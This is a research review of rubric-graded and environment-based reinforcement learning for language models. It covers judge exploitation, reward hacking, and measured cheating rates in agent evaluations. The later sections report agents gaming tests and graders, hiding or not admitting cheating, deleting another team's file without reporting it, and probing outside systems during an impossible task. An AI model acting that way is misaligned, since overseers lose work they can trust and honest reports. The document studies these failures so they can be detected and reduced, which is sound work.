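| Author of the rubric | Cost per rubric | HealthBench score after training |
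|---|---|---|
| Physicians | About $29.50 | 34.8% |
| A model with a reference answer | About $0.02, plus the answer | 35.9% |
| A model alone | About $0.02 | 32.0% |

Without a rubric, the trained model scored 23.9% when the judge saw only the response and 31.7% when it also saw a reference answer. Either a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The difference between the first two rows is probably noise, because the second row's setup appears to have scored 37.2% in another comparison. In that comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the negative criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest the negative criteria didn't help because models are bad at anticipating which mistakes a policy will make.

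Using a larger model to write the rubrics didn't make up for the missing reference answer. Rubrics from a 7B Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and those from a 72B one led to 32.7%. In *RubricBench* (2026), model judges choosing between responses were about 26 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own, and the gap was about as large for frontier models as for small ones. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a finding that adding model-written rubrics brings diminishing returns, while adding human-written ones keeps helping.

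One reason is that a generated criterion can name the right topic without giving the right answer. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared generated finance rubrics with experts' rubrics on three benchmarks. Its expert-guided method matched 41% to 81% of the experts' criteria, including their expected values. A competing method, Qworld, covered more of the experts' topics, but its ranking of responses agreed least with the ranking from the experts' rubrics. For the cargo-bike memo, the criterion "States the VAT rate" is little use to a judge that doesn't have the correct rate.

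Expert rubrics are expensive, but much cheaper than having experts grade every response. A training run like R1-Zero's would need about 333,000 rubrics if no question were repeated. At $29.50 each, they would cost about $10 million, compared with $458 million for expert grading. Rubrics for work like GDPval's would cost more, since this estimate allows 18 minutes to write each one, which is probably too short for a task that takes a day.

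Marking responses against a rubric can be very cheap. In a small instruction-following experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the AI judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so the judge cost less than a tenth of a cent per response.

A reference answer saves the expert from writing criteria, but somebody has to write the answer. That is easy for a short medical question. For a task like GDPval's, a professional would have to do the whole job, which costs far more than a $30 rubric. A consultancy could instead use good memos from its archive as reference answers, provided the rubric can also accept recommendations that differ from the memo's.

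### Telling excellent work from good work

A rubric of basic requirements stops being useful once the policy meets them all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the ranking of the best responses matters most for training. Ideal training weights responses exponentially by reward, so the highest-scoring ones dominate when β, the strength of the KL penalty, is low.

Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the original policy's responses. One proxy ranks everything correctly, another reverses the order of the worst half, and a third reverses the order of the best half. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives these win rates against the original policy:

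| Proxy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 98% |
| Worst half reversed | 90% | 98% |
| Best half reversed | 60% | 52% |

The proxy's mistakes in ranking the worst responses do almost no harm. But when it reverses the order of the best half, relaxing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.02 returns the policy nearly to its starting point of 50%. The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out worthless responses that earn a top score by exploiting the proxy's flaws.

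To help a rubric distinguish between strong responses, Zhang and colleagues have a model compare two of them and add criteria that separate them. They then rescore all the candidates and repeat the process with the new top two. In one medical example, both responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added credit for urgent imaging and for naming other nerves that might be affected. The first response then scored 25 out of 27 and the second scored 22.

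The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
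| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The unrefined rubric had a lower win rate than an ordinary reward model, so listing criteria wasn't enough. Refinement also delayed overoptimisation, although quality still fell late in long runs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, which favours the method. But results on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, show the same overall pattern.

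*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also selects for criteria that distinguish between responses, using the share of example responses that pass each one. Training on its rubrics gave a HealthBench score 4.5% higher than training on rubrics from the strongest competing generator.

Even the refined rubrics had trouble ranking strong responses. Without refinement, rubrics ranked 40.3% of pairs of Qwen3-8B responses the same way as GPT-4.1, and refinement with the varied excellent pairs raised this to 47.9%. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so this isn't worse than guessing, but the rubric still failed to pick the better response about half the time. Refinement also needs examples better than the policy's usual work, which Zhang and colleagues took from stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company training the strongest model available would have to get them another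 way, such as by letting its own model think longer and revise its drafts, or by paying experts to write them.

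## How do trained models exploit rubrics, and what reduces it?

Refining the rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* delayed overoptimisation, but quality still fell late in long runs. This could be because the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet. Or the response may meet the criteria and still be worse, because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes experimentally.

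The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of AI-generated rubrics. In each run, a single AI judge supplied the reward, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked Qwen's answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On Qwen's answers from before GRPO training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

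### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, meaning that it marked them as met now but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

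Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points. If all three panel members reject the 5-point criterion and accept the other two, the rate is 50%. If any member accepts the 5-point criterion, the rate is zero, so disagreement within the panel counts in the policy's favor.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
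| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the panel rejected most of the policy's new credits. This exploitation rate could rise just because real improvements become rarer, but the panel's own scores also fell late in training. In medicine they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept climbing. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4% to 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, compared with 31.6% under the strong judge. Training with the weak judge still left the policy better than no training, but continuing for longer made it worse. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no less prone to exploitation in medicine, where the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

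The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its marks with about 3,200 marks by human experts in each subject. The panel members had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81, the strong training judge 0.80, and the weak one about 0.75. Since the strong judge matched the experts as well as the panel members did, the panel may have been wrong about some of the 15% to 28% it rejected. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

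AI models then sorted 53,447 of the rejected credits by the kind of mistake the judge had made. They fell into three groups of similar size, which the cargo-bike memo can illustrate:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | Memo that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names three competitors and gives each one's prices | Names three but prices only one |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why a trial should come before a national launch | Recommends a trial without giving a reason |
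| Accepting a related point | 29.4% | States the VAT rate for cargo bikes | Discusses vehicle taxes in general |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers could prevent many mistakes of the first kind by following PRBench's rule that each criterion should cover only one point. The other two kinds depend more on how carefully the judge reads.

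*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether judges check for the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting the content that met it and leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

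A policy can also claim that its answer satisfies the rubric when the required derivation or explanation is missing, as one increasingly did in *OPD Before RL* (2026). After 600 steps, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score gave GRPO no training signal on those prompts. The researchers regraded suspicious responses with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each mark.

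### Worse answers that meet more criteria

A better judge can't correct a rubric that asks for the wrong things. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without seeing the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

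| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The instructions for the rubric-free comparison probably contributed to the result, since judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice but not neutral. On HealthBench questions the effect was much smaller. The rubric-free judges preferred the original in 57% of the cases with a clear winner, and its overall rating was 0.24 points higher.

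Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is that rubrics mostly reward including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase, from 26% to 60%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Listing every way an answer could mislead or waste the reader's time is harder than listing the facts it should contain.

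They caution that this evidence is correlational. As the policy met more "include" criteria, its answers became longer and contained more false claims, but they didn't test whether a policy trained on rubrics with more penalties would avoid these problems. Gunjal and colleagues had removed negative criteria from their rubrics and seen no effect on HealthBench scores, though those scores might not reflect the harm.

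*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a different cause by changing only how the reward combines points. When the reward adds them up, a response can make up for missing the most important advice by collecting easier points. Suppose a rubric for a baby's fever has five equally weighted criteria: asking the baby's age, saying when to seek urgent care, and advising on fluids, medicine and taking a temperature. An answer that omits only the urgent care advice still scores 0.8 out of 1. If the first two criteria count only when the answer meets both, the same answer scores 0.6.

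Qwen3-4B received two scores after training on medical rubrics. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, and appropriateness uses a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for this user.

| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on added-up marks | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped marks, with a condition that voids each group | 35.0 | 36.8 |

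When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on summed rubric scores replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the whole problem. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only once the policy had stopped learning. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. This intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but even the full repair left the policy well below its untrained level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria.

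The damage also varied by subject. When two AI judges compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model 66% and 94% of the time, but both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue. In science, one preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%, so a single judge working without a rubric can be very unreliable. The three judges in the medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed more closely, each preferring the original model on 68% to 73% of questions.

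### Noticing when to stop

Calling three frontier models on every criterion throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning that uses only the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalisation gap. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

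gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40) − log(0.50) = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11, and the policy writes more like it would if it could see the rubric. This is a useful target because the untrained policy already scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could see the rubric, and 0.25 when it couldn't.

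In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked, coming closest to zero, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's scores didn't reveal the panel's peak, since they were highest at or near the end of training. But using the gap to decide when to stop helped only modestly. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping where the weak judge's score peaked lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of the panel's score, while stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13. Each setup also had only one training run.

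The gap can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL for comparing ways of detecting such problems. Normally nobody knows exactly when a policy began to exploit its judge, so the researchers planted a known bias:

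reward = judge's score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained with a reward bonus for one of four features: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. Each bonus was tried on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench questions, and the model learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. With the self-praise bonus, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

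On HealthBench, the policy started exploiting blessings at about step 68 but self-praise only at about step 460. The timing depended largely on how common the feature was in good answers, relative to bad ones, early in training. Blessings were about equally common in both (odds ratio 1.02), while self-praise was rarer in good answers (0.57), so training for quality initially discouraged it. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six cases, but it suggests that policies will first exploit features that tend to accompany good work, such as apologies in customer replies.

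Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs to find when exploitation began. It had access to the responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was off by 33 steps using the same underlying model. A simpler monitor that checked the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points missed three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

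Five of the researchers labelled 120 responses for signs of the planted trick, without knowing which stage of training each response came from. Their labels agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90). This task was easier than judging quality because they knew which trick to look for.

### Changing how much each criterion counts

AI judges also scored most of the tests of the fixes described below. The main exceptions used benchmarks with answer keys, such as GPQA-Diamond, and they provide the strongest evidence.

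The simplest fix is to vary which criteria are rewarded at each step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward and draws a new selection at the next step. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The judge marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

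Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first disappears half the time and the second only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and haven't proved that it explains their results.

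They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and scored it with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score in medicine than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most was worse still, at 27.0, perhaps because these included the ones the policy was learning to exploit.

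Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria are almost the same and each has an even chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the late scores further in both subjects and at every policy size.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) looked for qualities that get worse while the total score rises. It sorted the criteria for chat into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total rose during training, but scores for conciseness, which is part of communication style, steadily fell. Few criteria concerned conciseness, so the policy could gain more on other criteria than it lost on those.

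Their repair has responses compete separately in each group. Suppose nine of a rubric's ten points are for content and one is for style. Response A gets seven content points and no style point, and response B gets five and one, so A wins by 7 to 6. The repair applies GRPO's advantage formula to each group separately. If these are the only two responses, A scores +1 on content and −1 on style, B scores the opposite, and they tie. These are Qwen3-4B's average results between steps 400 and 600:

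| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric score | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Rebalanced groups | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The largest gain over the ordinary score was nine points, on GPQA-Diamond. Rebalancing hardly beat dropout with the medical rubrics, possibly because they were already more evenly balanced. Averaging the groups without first putting them on a common scale lowered the Arena-Hard score to 64.8, below the ordinary rubric's.

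Rebalancing can't add a quality that is missing from the rubric, so Xia and colleagues also used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. On its own, it produced a score of 77.1 on Arena-Hard, almost ten points higher than the ordinary rubric did. They then removed the part of the reward model's score that the rubric's groups already explained and combined the rest with the rubric, which raised the Arena-Hard score to 79.6. For general chat, then, the rubric was a useful supplement to a reward model but a poor replacement for one. This result may not carry over to professional work, where few specialised reward models exist. Arena-Hard's AI judge may also favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model.

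### Revising the rubric during training

Another approach is to add criteria as the policy's behaviour changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), an AI model compares the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight new criteria, which the judge uses alongside the original human-written ones.

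In their example, a student asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses say this. One usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility in acid. The original rubric scores them equally, but a new criterion can reward the useful addition.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and report improvements of up to eight points over fixed human-written rubrics, on tests that included GPQA-Diamond and Arena-Hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers to their own test questions. The method is unlikely to catch a fact or fault that both responses miss, because its instructions forbid adding criteria that don't come from one of the two responses.

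Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the judging and the rubric. The judge scores whether the response satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest of the three scores counts. Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also clarifies vague wording, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewording only if this brings the judge's scores closer to those of a reference panel of AI models on other responses.

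Fan and Yoon report gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed rubric on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with expert-labelled answers. But other training algorithms achieved most of this without MetaRubric:

| Policy | Before training | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
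| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beat the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, and each result comes from a single training run. On HealthBench-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, it beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that adding criteria isn't enough if the way they are scored stays the same. For example, if a policy starts inventing statistics, a new criterion about evidence may barely lower its total score, whereas a separate penalty can remove most of the reward. Every five steps, an AI agent in their system examines recent responses and their scores, then proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores are combined. It tests each proposal on the same recorded responses and keeps the current version if no proposal is better.

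In an experiment with EvoRS, Qwen3-4B was trained on writing and its answers were checked for signs of reward hacking from a predefined list. The rate of answers with these signs was 7.7% before training, 14% to 15% after training with fixed rubrics, 10% to 11% with methods that changed only the criteria, and 6.5% with EvoRS. The difference in writing quality was much smaller, with EvoRS scoring 57.0 and the best alternative 56.5. In role-play, EvoRS raised the quality score from 60.9 to 65.7, while all four alternatives lowered it. Three AI judges gave these quality scores.

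In two studies, a final rubric from one run worked poorly when reused from the start of another. When Li and colleagues did this with their final reward system, the role-play score was 60.6, slightly worse than without any training. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B with the final MetaRubric rubric, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 when the rubric changed during training and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. Criteria that correct a policy's late mistakes may be poorly suited to the start of training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training and presents this as a complement to methods such as dropout. The two retraining results suggest that such repairs won't be enough by themselves, and that developers will have to keep checking and revising rubrics during each new run.

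## What goes wrong when agents are rewarded by tests and simulated workplaces?

Many of the failures in rubric training began with an AI judge giving credit for something that wasn't in the response. Developers can often do without a judge when training an agent, because the agent leaves behind files and settings that a program can inspect. They put the agent in an RL environment, a simulation that contains a task, the tools and files needed for it, and a grader.

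### A code repository and a cloned spreadsheet

In a typical coding environment, the agent might receive the source code of an online shop and a complaint that the checkout applies discount codes twice. It can read and edit the files and run commands. When it stops, the grader runs tests. Some place orders with a discount code, and these failed on the original code. Others check features that already worked, such as refunds. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The environment then resets to the same starting point for the next attempt.

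Office work takes more preparation because a developer can't use a half-trained agent on a company's real accounts. Someone must first build a clone, a working imitation of the software that a program can copy, reset and inspect. In a cloned spreadsheet program, the task might be to match March's bank payments to invoices and put the total still owed in cell B12. The grader opens the saved file and checks that B12 contains the correct total, 48,210.

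That check is objective, but it covers only a small part of the job. The agent would pass if it typed in the number instead of writing a formula, and the total would then be wrong as soon as another customer paid. It would also pass if it deleted the payments it couldn't match. A developer can add checks for formulas and missing rows, but only after thinking of these faults. The clone also leaves out the rest of the office, where a bookkeeper could ask a colleague about an odd payment.

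### Passing the tests with bad work

Code can do what the tests require and still be dangerous to use. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran coding agents on real-world tasks and checked separately whether their code worked and whether it was secure:

| Agent | Passed functional tests | Passed security checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5 points |
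| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0 points |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3 points |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3 points |

The last column shows the smallest possible share of tasks on which the code worked but failed the security checks. A reward based only on functional tests would give that code full marks. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on both measures, but the gap between the two measures hardly changed. The company flagged 16 of Astra's results as possible cheating and cleared them all, so the insecure code apparently came from ordinary attempts to do the task. Endor Labs, which designed the benchmark, is a security vendor and has some interest in finding insecure code.

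Training can also favour solutions that work only on the cases the grader checks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to work out a logical rule from examples. Suppose a model sees twelve parcels, and the rule is that those under two kilos go by air. It can state the rule or list the parcels that went by air, and a grader that checks only these twelve parcels accepts both answers. In the study, models trained with verifiable rewards systematically listed the label of each example instead of finding the rule. The equivalent in the online shop would be code that returns the expected totals for the test orders but leaves the discount bug in place. Testing on new parcels or new orders would expose these shortcuts.

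Sometimes an agent finds the answer instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. For example, a repository may contain traces of a later version in which programmers had already fixed the bug. In *Recall, not reasoning* (2026), Compagna found that solutions left in the workspace inflated some coding agents' scores, and fixes the models had memorized from published code inflated others. Such leaks make a model look better than it is on a benchmark, but they do more harm in training, because the reward reinforces searching for leaks instead of repairing code.

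### How often do current agents cheat?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. Hacking is part of the task, but rules limit what the agent may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. An AI monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions and flagged any attempt to cheat, including unsuccessful ones.

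*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from 475 runs of each of five models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Chance could move each figure by two or three points, so the order of models with similar rates means little. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more.

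When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

An impossible task is especially harmful in training because cheating is the only behaviour it can reinforce. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly and score 0, while one cheats successfully and scores 1. GRPO's formula gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26.

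The security company Gray Swan tests agents on more ordinary work, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A grader that measured only free space would have rewarded the deletion.

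The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but smaller gaps may not mean much. Each scenario counts for four percentage points of the average, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

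AISI and Gray Swan measured cheating differently, so their figures can't establish whether agents cheat less at ordinary work than at hacking, or whether cheating fell between July and December. AISI counted attempts to break the rules of tasks that already involve attacking systems. Gray Swan used different tasks and a definition that includes damaging side effects, and GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than any model in the AISI study. A stricter monitor or more tempting tasks would raise either figure.

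The wording of the instructions can change how often models cheat severalfold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and checked the records of all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. They passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. A prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating to 8.5%. However, it made four models cheat more, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier NIST estimate of 0.3% for logs from the benchmark Cybench.

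Agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The rate was 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat also raised the rate of cheating on a new problem from 32% to 70%. A single cheating rate for a model therefore omits much of what determines whether it cheats.

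*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding and command-line tasks and uses a program, rather than a monitor, to detect when an agent exploits them. This makes the counts of exploits more reliable, but they cover only the planted loopholes, and an agent may find others.

### Do models come to care about the grader?

Some evidence suggests that when an agent learns to cheat on coding tests, the effects can extend beyond the particular tricks it learned. The research group EleutherAI built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed grader. In its paper *Investigating reward hacking*, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models became better at exploiting kinds of flaw they hadn't trained on, whether or not the prompt told them to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training runs in which the small open model Olmo 7B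 learned to hack its rewards and also began to misbehave in other ways.

More generally, a model may learn to look for whatever its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and give an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model. When a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

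A reward-seeking model is usually hard to recognise. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves just like one that is trying to do what the developer wants. Reading its reasoning isn't enough, because it can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers is also an unreliable test, since a capable model may suspect it is being tested and act accordingly.

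Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. One copy of the model trained on each set, and both copies then did the same programming tasks. The measure is:

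grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of about zero.

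The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. An earlier version described the preferences of only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was trying to please the leadership or to obey the law itself.

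To test the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured whichever party each version was trained to please. The team also tested a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to hack rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similarly trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 changed much less, according to the team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). This matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi version had only weakly learned to hack rewards.

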